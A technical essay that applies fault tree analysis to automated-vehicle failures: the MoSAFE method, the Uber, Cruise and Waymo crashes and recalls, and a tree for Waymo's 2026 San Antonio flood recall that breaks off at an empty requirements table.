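Under ISO 21448, engineers look for insufficiencies, but the standard gives no detailed method for tracing one through the software. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) propose a method that keeps the fault tree but redefines its events as patterns over time. A detector that misses a stopped car in one camera or lidar frame usually does no harm, because it finds the car in the next, but if it misses the car for three seconds, there may be a crash. An event in MoSAFE might therefore be "the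 detector misses the car in at least 19 of 150 frames". Each event still either happens or does not, which was Dai's complaint about classical trees.

Their example is an automated car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (about 34 mph). The vehicle is 117.5 metres away and the car should stop 5 metres short of it. At each moment the driving policy calculates the deceleration it needs,

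*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − 5))

where *v* is the car's speed and *d* the distance to the vehicle in metres. It starts to brake when this reaches a comfortable 1 m/s² and can brake at up to 8 m/s².

Czarnecki and Kuwajima first confirm that the policy always stops the car at the right place when it has correct information about speed and distance. They then interrupt the braking in a mathematical model and calculate when the car can no longer recover. In the worst case, where the car accelerates during the interruption, a total of 1.97 seconds without braking is enough for contact. Interruptions totalling more than 3.57 seconds can cause an impact above 10.3 m/s, which falls in the range for the most severe class of injury.

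The timing of the interruptions matters as well as their total length. In one of their examples, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact. They state a theorem that, for any series of interruptions, a single one of the same total length can produce a harder impact. An analyst can therefore set a safe limit on the total without examining every possible sequence. With time steps of a tenth of a second, a crash requires at least 19 steps without braking out of the 150 that the approach may take.

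This pattern of lost braking is the top event. The analysis then moves backwards through the software, one component at a time, and finds the weakest precondition of each pattern. In programming theory, this is the least restrictive condition on the input that still guarantees a given output. Here it is the set of all sequences of input errors that would produce the hazardous pattern.

The driving policy does not brake when it receives no report of an obstacle, so 19 steps without a report produce 19 steps without braking. The component before it is a tracker, which keeps an object in the scene for a few frames after the detector loses it. Some missed frames therefore have no effect, and the exact set of harmful sequences is hard to write down. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a larger, simpler set instead, which contains every sequence with at least 19 missed frames. Some of those sequences are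 harmless, so the calculated risk can be too high but not too low.

The finished tree is a chain in which missed detections cause lost tracks, which cause lost braking. If a component can receive two wrong inputs at once, such as a lost track and a speed estimate that is too low, the chain branches into the usual AND and OR gates.

The backward analysis stops at the detector, because nobody can write down the set of all images in which a neural network will overlook a car. Engineers have to measure how often the hazardous pattern occurs in tests, separately for different kinds of vehicle, road and weather, and multiply each result by how often the car meets those conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima depart here from ISO 21448, which calls for identifying the triggering conditions. They consider it often impossible to establish why a network missed an object, and unnecessary as long as the error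 rate in each set of conditions is known. For floods, the test data would need enough recordings of flooded roads to measure that rate.

### What the braking test found

To check the model, Czarnecki and Kuwajima made the detector in a real automated driving system miss the stationary vehicle while the system drove a simulated 2015 Lincoln MKZ. They first adjusted the model to this car's braking and reaction times. It then predicted that the system could safely miss 7 frames, or 16 if the tracker had already found the vehicle and could bridge another 9. They ran the simulation 100 times for each number of consecutive missed frames from 23 to 27, with the gap at the most dangerous moment. The car never collided at 23 frames, collided in 17% of runs at 24, and collided in every run at 27.

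The model was conservative mainly because it assumed full acceleration whenever braking stopped, and the simulated car accelerated less. Czarnecki and Kuwajima then use 24 missed frames out of 56, the longest this car takes to stop, as the pattern whose probability engineers should limit. This is less conservative, because a hundred runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, whereas the limit of 16 holds for every sequence as long as the model's assumptions do.

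The same reasoning applies to the flooded dip. Suppose the water becomes recognisable at 85 metres, the software processes ten frames a second, and the car again needs 62 metres to stop from 40 mph. The car can still stop in time if the software misses the water in the first 12 frames, but if it also misses it in the 13th, the car enters the water at low speed. For this car on this road, a detection failure therefore means missing the water in at least the first 13 frames, which an investigator could count in the car's log.

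A policy that slows the car for possible floodwater but lets it continue would fail the first check in the analysis, because the car would enter the water even with perfect information. Under Czarnecki and Kuwajima's own policy, a car that brakes at only half the calculated deceleration overshoots its stopping point by less than 2 metres, because the policy keeps recalculating as the distance shrinks. A policy that only reduces speed sets no stopping point, so nothing corrects the braking as the car nears the water.

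If the measured error rate is too high, engineers can improve the detector, make the later components more tolerant of its errors, or restrict the ODD to exclude conditions in which the detector does badly. The method uses the ODD only for this last remedy. Its template for a safety argument assumes that the car is within its ODD, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a complete argument would also have to cover how the car recognises and handles conditions outside it.

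They also exclude systems made up mainly of neural networks, whose stages exchange numbers with no readable meaning. An analyst can still calculate how much lost braking leads such a car to crash, but cannot trace the loss step by step to a wrong label or rule.

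## Crashes and recalls from 2018 to 2025 in which the car had seen the hazard

A car can also lose braking time while the hazard is in view. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its ADS had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

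### A pedestrian without a correct predicted path

The car, a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat, was travelling at about 44 mph. As the woman walked across the road from its left, the software kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
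| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and static by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and on its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned to its label. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as static. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane.

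ATG's software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which ATG defined as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to change the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then withheld braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because ATG was concerned about false alarms. After that second, it would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

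The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 8.4 m/s², which is over ATG's limit. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, but braking that builds up by 5 m/s² each second takes 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Even without the delay, a car braking within ATG's limits would have hit her at more than 30 mph. The delay therefore mattered less than the failure to predict her path. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped before reaching her by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, but the software predicted no conflict during that time.

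In a fault tree, the collision sits above an AND gate with three inputs: the ADS does not brake in time, the operator does not, and Volvo's emergency braking does not. The last input had a probability of 1, because Volvo's system switched off whenever ATG's was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The operator was streaming a video on her phone. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

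In the branch beneath the ADS, the wrong labels are partly a detection failure, since the software detected an object but did not recognize it as a pedestrian. The discarded positions, the missing goal and the delay were design choices that better sensors would not have changed. NTSB is not entirely consistent about how the label and the goal are connected. It attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk in one passage, but in another it writes that the software could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk.

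An ODD-handling failure is harder to argue because the car was on an approved route, and ATG's limits allowed 45 mph, dry roads and darkness. But ATG's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions. ATG knew that people crossed this way and had written no provision for it.

After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It also removed the delay. In ATG's own simulation, the software of September 2018 labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres and braked in time. Because ATG had changed several things at once, the simulation does not show which of them would have been enough.

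### A collision misread as a side impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver's Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) builds a timeline from an inquiry report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released, including a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

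The first contact and the dragging have different causes, so an analyst has to choose one of them as the top event. Before the first contact, the ADS had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her in view of the car's camera, 2.9 seconds before the car did. About a second later the ADS lost track of her, and after that it identified her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, and braking immediately would have avoided hitting her. The ADS commanded braking about half a second later, in response to an unidentified object in the road.

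The ADS's response to the collision caused the dragging. Cruise described the mechanism in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 units of its software. A collision detection subsystem selected the car's response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. On 2 October the subsystem misclassified a frontal collision as a lateral one and commanded the car to pull over.

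The misreading occurred partly because the woman was so close to the car that its body largely hid her from the lidar. Her legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving off. It stopped again only because the software detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

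For the dragging, the central AND gate has two inputs:

- The ADS reads the impact as a side impact.
- After a side impact, the ADS may pull over without waiting for a person to confirm that it is safe.

The misreading was a perception failure. The car followed its rules when it pulled over in response to that reading, so the pullover was a command fault in classical fault tree terms. Allowing the car to move without confirmation was a matter of policy. Exponent also found that a mapping error contributed to the movement, and it identified no hardware or software failure.

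Cruise changed the subsystem and reported that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. Koopman also recommends requiring the car to wait for remote operators' confirmation before it moves after a collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving, and that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. Waiting leaves the car standing in traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have influenced the design. He still considers a brief wait worthwhile, because a car that has just hit something has unusually poor information about its surroundings.

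Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. No traffic data will show whether the correction works, because Cruise had ceased business and none of its software was driving on public roads when NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) closed the agency's investigation.

### A pole with a low damage score

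A Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley on 21 May 2024, at low speed and with nobody on board, while it was pulling over. Waymo recalled the software and maps of 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
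2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The four conditions are joined by an AND gate and form a single minimal cut set, so removing any one of them prevents the collision. The fourth condition implies that a dustbin beside the pole might have prevented it.

Waymo did not define the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do, so that a car can drive over a plastic bag but not into a wall. The software had evidently perceived the pole, because it had scored it, but the score was too low and the car continued its pullover. The crash therefore belongs on the policy branch, although Waymo assigns the score to the perception system. The software could make the same kind of error with floodwater if it labelled the water correctly but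 rated it as harmless.

The missing road edge is a different kind of fault from the software's scoring of the pole. Waymo said its map update ensured that the map met the company's specifications near poles, which implies that the old map did not. But the software may have scored the pole exactly as its designers intended.

Waymo made both corrections, although either would be enough if it were perfect. Both could still fail at the same pole from a common cause. The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* describes the alley as lined with poles at street level inside yellow lines, a layout that might mislead both mapmakers and software.

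NHTSA listed the crash two days later among 31 incidents it was investigating. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) states that several of them involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The agency asked Waymo to explain the ADS's decision-making in each incident.

### Two instructions at a stopped school bus

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. Its explanation of the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is more detailed than its explanation of the pole crash.

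The ADS already had features to keep a car from impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a software release with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and it deployed the release broadly in mid-September. With the new method, the ADS sometimes determined, while yielding to a school bus, that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

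Waymo did not describe the predictions. The software may have predicted that a bus letting children off was about to pull away. A car waiting in front of the bus would then appear to be blocking it, and moving would be sensible if the bus really were leaving.

As a fault tree, the behaviour looks like this:

- A car that is yielding to a school bus drives on while the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out (AND)
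  - *R*: the ADS may move to clear the way for a priority vehicle, even while it is yielding to a school bus
  - The ADS determines that it is impeding the bus or another priority vehicle (AND)
    - *N*: the car uses the prediction method of the 20 August release
    - *X*: the encounter is one that this method misjudges

The top event is *T* = *RNX*. Neither the old rule nor the new method is enough to cause it:

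| Rule *R* in force | New method *N* in use | Car at a stopped school bus | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Keeps yielding | Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release |
| No | Yes | Keeps yielding | The ADS may misjudge the bus, but has no instruction to act on the error |
| Yes | Yes | Drives on in some encounters | Waymo links 12 citations to the behaviour |

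The remedy removed *R*, so the updated ADS no longer gives clearing the way priority over remaining stationary for a school bus. Waymo did not report whether it also changed the prediction method. If it kept the method, the second row describes the updated cars.

This was a policy failure because the cars had perceived the bus and begun to yield, but a decision rule then made them take the wrong action. The cars also wrongly predicted what road users meant to do. In ISO 21448 terms, the missing order of precedence between the two instructions is an insufficiency of specification.

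### An AND gate with one input always true

The tree's only cut set contains three events, but the system was less well protected than this suggests, because *R* was part of the software in every car. Its probability was therefore 1 both before and after the August release. Only a correct judgement about whether it was in the way kept a car in place at a school bus. Once every car also had the new method, the probability of *N* was 1 too, and whether a car drove on depended only on *X*.

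An analyst who had drawn the fault tree before August could have seen that the rule was safe only if the judgement it relied on was right. Testing the new prediction method alone might not have revealed the problem, because a wrong prediction about a bus does no harm until something acts on it. Testers would have needed to combine a stopped school bus, the new method and the old rule in the same trial.

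Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, its engineers identified the behaviour while investigating an increase in cars passing buses. The company began installing a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first known case, and finished on 17 November. It knows of no collisions related to the behaviour.

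NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same day, 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this incident from a media report, whereas Waymo found its first case through its own monitoring. Neither document identifies the two as the same event, and they differ on whether the car stopped or only slowed.

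### Other ways past the bus

Waymo's explanation may not cover every car that passed a school bus. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before the increase. The agency also judged earlier incidents likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. A complete tree would therefore have an OR gate at the top, with *RNX* as one input and a diamond for causes that nobody has yet described as the other.

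Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Axios doesn't give their dates, so some may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which took 12 days to install. Otherwise, the fix was incomplete or the cars had passed the bus for another reason. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, which would have protected children whatever the cause. Waymo declined and said it believed its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers. That comparison is relevant to whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't identify the cause.

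Remote assistance could be one of the undeveloped causes. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked what criteria the ADS or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. If an assistant approved any of these manoeuvres, the tree needs a branch for a wrong instruction from outside the car, because correcting the priority rule would not prevent such an instruction.

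The agency also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to estimate how often the new method misjudged one. The 12 citations give only a minimum number of violations, because they leave out those that nobody recorded and the first known case, which led to no citation.

For the school buses, Waymo named the rule and the software change that together caused the behaviour. Its 2026 filings are less specific. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, Waymo attributed the behaviour to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so it is unclear whether policy, detection or both were at fault. In the flood recall published by NHTSA, Waymo did not name the rule that let the car continue.

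## The San Antonio flood of April 2026 as a fault tree

Heavy rain fell on San Antonio on Monday 20 April 2026, and the airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm), according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). That night an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Waymo did not say where the flood took the car, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo pauses operations in San Antonio* (2026). Retrieving it from the creek near Pletz Park took most of that Friday, according to a San Antonio Express-News story that also ran in Government Technology as *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

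It was the second flood to catch a Waymo car in the city that month. About two weeks earlier, high water had stranded another near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive. That car was empty too, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). A storm in Phoenix the previous September had also trapped some Waymo cars with passengers on board, and the company had stopped service there for three days.

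### The recall as Waymo filed it

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the event on Friday 24 April, the day the car was retrieved, and decided to conduct a recall. The board can hardly have waited for an examination of the car, so it presumably relied on data the car had already transmitted. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, dates Waymo's report to 1 May, the last of the five working days the rules allow.

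Recall 26E026 covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's ADS in 3,791 vehicles, with production dates from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

The most important statement in the report NHTSA published is in the chronology, which says that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo describes the defect as a general pattern in which its cars, on higher-speed roads, may slow but not stop when they detect a potentially untraversable flooded lane. Waymo does not define "higher-speed", and the only speed figure in the report is the 40 mph limit of the road in San Antonio.

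Waymo left the cause field blank. It did the same in its July report on freeway construction zones, also published by NHTSA, so the blank alone does not indicate that the flood was unusually hard to explain. The July report did, however, name two possible causes in its description of the defect.

Other accounts of the recall are less exact than Waymo's filing. In its letter, NHTSA wrote that the software may allow a vehicle to slow and then drive into "standing water". The letter does not mention that the vehicle detected the water, so an analyst who had only the letter could not rule out that it slowed for some other reason and never detected the water. The San Antonio water was also moving rather than standing, since it carried the car away. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that the defect had caused "some vehicles" to drive into flooded roads,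 but Waymo described a single event in its filing. The tree below therefore follows the filing where the accounts differ.

### The head of the tree

The top event is that the car enters an untraversable lane. An analyst could instead choose "the flood carries the car away", but that event also depends on the current after the car enters, and it excludes cars that only get stuck.

The choice also depends on when the lane became untraversable. Waymo wrote in its filing that the car "encountered an untraversable flooded section", but a spokesman told the Express-News that the car was "caught in the rising waters". If the water was shallow when the car drove in and rose afterwards, the car entered a traversable lane, and the top event did not occur. The filing is the better evidence, because Waymo submitted it under federal reporting rules and after its Safety Board's review.

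The top event has two immediate causes: an untraversable lane lies on the car's path, and the car does not stop before it. Both are necessary, so an AND gate joins them. "Stop" here includes turning off before the water.

### Why the flooded lane was on the car's path

The first input needs another AND gate, because floodwater must make the lane untraversable and the operating limits must fail to keep the car off it. Putting the faults in the limits directly beneath the first input, under an OR gate, would wrongly imply that a missing limit could cause that input without a flood.

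To protect the car, an operating limit must cover the condition, trigger in time and govern what the car then does. The limits fail if any of these steps fails, so an OR gate joins three events:

Perhaps no limit covered the condition. Waymo might have had a rule for hurricanes but none for flash floods, or it might have closed known creek crossings but not this road.

A limit may be sound but trigger too late. Suppose forecasters issue a warning at 9:00 pm, the car enters the water at 9:05 and the closure doesn't reach the car until 9:10.

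The car may also fail to obey a limit already in force, for example by finishing its current trip on the old route. The time when the closure reaches the car distinguishes this event from a late limit.

All three are ODD-handling failures if the operator should have excluded the condition. The tree does not depend on that judgement, because it records that no limit kept the car away, whether or not anyone could reasonably have written one.

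### Why the car did not stop

The second input comes from an OR gate that joins failures at each stage from sensor to brake. The ADS may fail to detect the water in time (the detection failure), or it may fail to command a stop (the policy failure). It may also command a stop that the car does not achieve, perhaps because its tyres slide on the wet road. This is a control failure and belongs to none of the three classes.

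The policy failure, in which the driving policy does not command a stop after the car detects water, divides into three events. The policy may have no rule to stop for water on this kind of road. Its rule may have too high a threshold, so that the car stops only when it is nearly certain that the water is deep. Or another goal, such as keeping up with traffic, may outrank the rule. A remote assistant's instruction to continue would belong under this last event if it took precedence over the rule.

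These events are harder to separate in a planner that learned from driving data, because nobody wrote the rule down. An engineer can still look for them in the car's behaviour.

The complete tree is:

- *T*: the car enters an untraversable lane (AND)
  - An untraversable lane lies on the car's path (AND)
    - *W*: floodwater makes the lane untraversable
    - No operating limit keeps the car off the lane (OR)
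      - *L*<sub>1</sub>: no limit covers the condition
      - *L*<sub>2</sub>: a limit covers it but triggers too late
      - *L*<sub>3</sub>: a limit is in force but the car does not obey it
  - The car does not stop before the lane (OR)
    - *D*: the ADS does not detect the water in time
    - The ADS detects the water in time but commands no stop (OR)
      - *P*<sub>1</sub>: the driving policy has no rule to stop on this kind of road
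      - *P*<sub>2</sub>: the rule's threshold for stopping is too high
      - *P*<sub>3</sub>: another goal ranks above stopping
    - *B*: the ADS commands a stop but the car does not achieve it

In Boolean notation,

*T* = *W*(*L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> + *L*<sub>3</sub>)(*D* + *P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>3</sub> + *B*)

Multiplying this out gives 15 minimal cut sets, each consisting of the flood, one fault in the operating limits and one fault in stopping. If the tree is complete, at least one of these combinations occurred in San Antonio, so an explanation of the event must include both kinds of fault. An investigator who established that the driving policy had no rule for 40 mph roads would still have to find out why the car was on that road in a flood.

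### The evidence on the limits

The flood certainly happened. Besides the rain at the airport, FOX Weather reported water rising rapidly in low-lying areas and at least one swift-water rescue northeast of the airport. The National Weather Service tagged both of the day's flash flood warnings "Considerable", the middle of its three threat levels.

If the times of the warnings and the time the car entered the water were both public, they would help show whether a limit was missing or came too late. If a warning came an hour before the car entered the water, a limit based on warnings would have had time to work, so either Waymo had no such limit for this road or its system was very slow. A warning only minutes before would make a late limit more likely. FOX Weather gives the date of the warnings but not the hour.

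Waymo's wording suggests that it had some protection against floods before 20 April. It wrote in the filing that it had introduced "additional" restrictions after the event, and it told the Express-News that it would "refine" its flood monitoring. Both words are consistent with earlier limits that left out this road or took effect too late.

There is less reason to suspect that the car disobeyed a limit on where or when it could drive. No public account mentions the road being closed at the time. The interim remedy added more such limits, an unlikely fix if the cars had been ignoring the existing ones.

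Knowing the location would let anyone check whether the road was a known flood crossing. If it was, leaving it open in a storm is harder to excuse. The stranding at McCullough Avenue had already shown Waymo that its limits could let a car reach high water in San Antonio. The company then had about two weeks to extend those limits, but the public record does not show what it changed in that time.

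### The evidence on stopping

Waymo said the car detected the water, which rules out a missed detection. Late detection is still possible, because Waymo didn't say how far away the water was when the car detected it, and a car that braked too late would also have slowed without stopping. But late detection fits the filing poorly, because "proceeded at reduced speed" is a strange description of a car that was trying to stop, and Waymo described the defect as a response to detecting the lane.

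The explanation that the car commanded a stop but failed to achieve it fits no better. Worn brakes would affect one car, whereas Waymo found the defect in its whole fleet. Any car could slide on wet asphalt, but Waymo would then have had to report that the ADS commanded a stop, and it reported no such command.

That leaves the three policy causes, all of which would be present in every car with the same software. The filing does not show which of them contributed. All three can depend on speed, because a car that stops on a fast road risks a collision from behind. The restriction to higher-speed roads is therefore not enough to establish *P*<sub>1</sub>, a missing rule, although Waymo's statement to FOX 7 Austin that the problem was "specific to higher-speed roadways" suggests that its cars already handled slower roads differently.

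For that reason, engineers might have written a stopping rule only for slower roads. Or they might have written one rule for all roads but required stronger evidence of deep water on fast ones. In that case, the threshold for slowing would be lower than the one for stopping, and the San Antonio water would have met only the lower one. The word "potentially" in the filing fits this explanation, if it reflects a label in the software and not just the writer's caution.

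Engineers might also have ranked avoiding a rear-end collision above stopping for water. Waymo has reported similar conflicts before and since. In its school bus report, published by NHTSA, the goal of not impeding priority vehicles overrode the duty to wait, and in the construction-zone report, avoiding other freeway hazards may have overridden avoiding the zone. These cases make *P*<sub>3</sub> plausible, but they also show that Waymo was willing to name such a conflict, so the absence of one from the flood report counts slightly against *P*<sub>3</sub>.

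The three causes would lead to different behaviour in a simulator. The table assumes that each cause acts alone and concerns only faster roads, and that there is traffic behind the car unless the heading excludes it. "Same water" means water like that in San Antonio, which the ADS labels as possibly untraversable.

| Policy cause | Same water, 25 mph road | Plainly deep water, 40 mph road | Same water, 40 mph road, nobody behind |
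|---|---|---|---|
| *P*<sub>1</sub>: no stopping rule for faster roads | Stops | Drives in | Drives in |
| *P*<sub>2</sub>: a higher threshold on faster roads | Stops | Stops | Drives in |
| *P*<sub>3</sub>: avoiding a rear-end collision ranks above stopping | Stops | Drives in | Stops |

Waymo could run these tests on the software of 20 April. The tests in the last two columns would be enough, because each cause gives a different pair of results.

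Outsiders cannot tell from the later repair what caused the failure. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo had updated its software to improve both floodwater detection and navigation by the time it resumed carrying passengers in the city in September. A company might well improve flood detection even after a failure of policy, because a car that stops more readily for water also needs to raise fewer false alarms.

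### The car that stopped in Austin

In early May 2026, a Waymo car stopped on North Lamar in Austin, just south of 5th Street, and blocked traffic. A viewer's video, reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road*, shows other vehicles having to move around it. The station said water over the road appeared to be the cause. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to the station's later report, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

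Neither report gives the speed limit on North Lamar or the depth of the water, so the stop there does not establish *P*<sub>1</sub> as the cause in San Antonio, where Waymo's cars would have had a rule to stop for water that did not apply on the faster road. If North Lamar counts as a slower road, the stop belongs in the first column of the table, where a stop is expected under all three causes. If it counts as a higher-speed road, the stop would be evidence against a missing rule, but it would still be consistent with a threshold that this water exceeded.

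The reason for the stop is uncertain. FOX 7 Austin asked Waymo for an explanation but did not report one, and an unrelated fault or an instruction from a remote assistant can also make a car stop in front of a puddle. The reports don't specify whether the car stopped before the water or in it. It may also not have been running the software of 20 April, because Waymo was working on further safeguards at the time.

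The drivers in the next lane add little evidence about the depth in front of the Waymo car, because roads usually slope towards the kerb and one lane can hold several inches more water than its neighbour. If the water was about as deep in both lanes, the car did not need to stop. That would show how low a threshold the car applied in Austin, but not which threshold applied on a 40 mph road in San Antonio.

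At most, the Austin stop is evidence against the broadest versions of two causes, that Waymo's policy had no rule to stop for water on any road and that it ranked the flow of traffic above stopping on every road. If the car did stop for water, neither version can be true. The term "higher-speed" in the filing had already made both unlikely.

### How the gates expose a missing requirement

The tree appears to give the car two layers of protection against a flood, namely the operating limits and the car's own ability to stop. As with the priority rule in the school bus recall, an input that is always true adds no protection. Suppose the driving policy has no stopping rule for 40 mph roads. *P*<sub>1</sub> is then true on every such road, the last bracket of the formula is always true, and what remains is

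*T* = *W*(*L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> + *L*<sub>3</sub>)

The top event now occurs exactly when the gate's first input is true. If no operating limit covers the road either, *L*<sub>1</sub> is true and the formula reduces to *T* = *W*, although the drawing still has all its branches.

An analyst can use this as a test by setting each barrier in the tree to missing, one at a time, and checking which barriers remain between the flood and the car. The result also matters for the interim remedy. Adding limits makes *L*<sub>1</sub> false on the roads they cover, but if the policy still lacks a rule, the car stays out of the water only if the limits are imposed in time and the car obeys them.

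The analyst can also use the tree to find gaps by comparing each event in a cut set with the system's written specification and checking whether any part departed from its required behaviour. For example, if the specification requires a closure to reach every car within two minutes and it takes ten, the system that distributes closures has failed.

But if the specification allows ten minutes and a flash flood can cover the road in five, the same late closure violates no requirement. A stopping threshold can be too high because a programmer entered the wrong number or because the specified number was wrong. For *L*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub>, there is usually no requirement to violate, because each event is the absence of a rule.

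In the cut set of *W*, *L*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub>, the flood is outside the system and the other two events are consistent with the specification. If the top event can occur while every part follows the specification, the specification must lack a requirement or contain a wrong one. We cannot tell from this which requirement the engineers should have written, because either a reliable limit or a reliable stopping rule would have prevented this combination of events.

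### From the tree to requirements

The fault tree describes how the car gets into the water. To find out what keeps it out, the analyst negates the tree with two rules named after the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan. Writing *X*′ for "*X* does not happen", they are

(*XY*)′ = *X*′ + *Y*′

(*X* + *Y*)′ = *X*′*Y*′

By the first rule, a combination fails to occur if any one of its members is absent. By the second, a list of alternatives is excluded only if every one of them is absent. Negating a tree therefore turns each AND gate into an OR gate, each OR gate into an AND gate, and each basic event into its opposite. For the flood tree the result is

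*T*′ = *W*′ + *L*<sub>1</sub>′*L*<sub>2</sub>′*L*<sub>3</sub>′ + *D*′*P*<sub>1</sub>′*P*<sub>2</sub>′*P*<sub>3</sub>′*B*′

The car stays out of an untraversable lane if there is no flood, if nothing goes wrong with the limits, or if nothing goes wrong with stopping. Waymo cannot control whether there is a flood. Each of the other two conditions is a full layer of protection, but a layer fails if any one of its requirements is missing.

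"Not *P*<sub>1</sub>" is not yet something that an engineer can build or test. The analyst has to restate each negated event as a positive requirement:

| Event | Requirement that excludes it |
|---|---|
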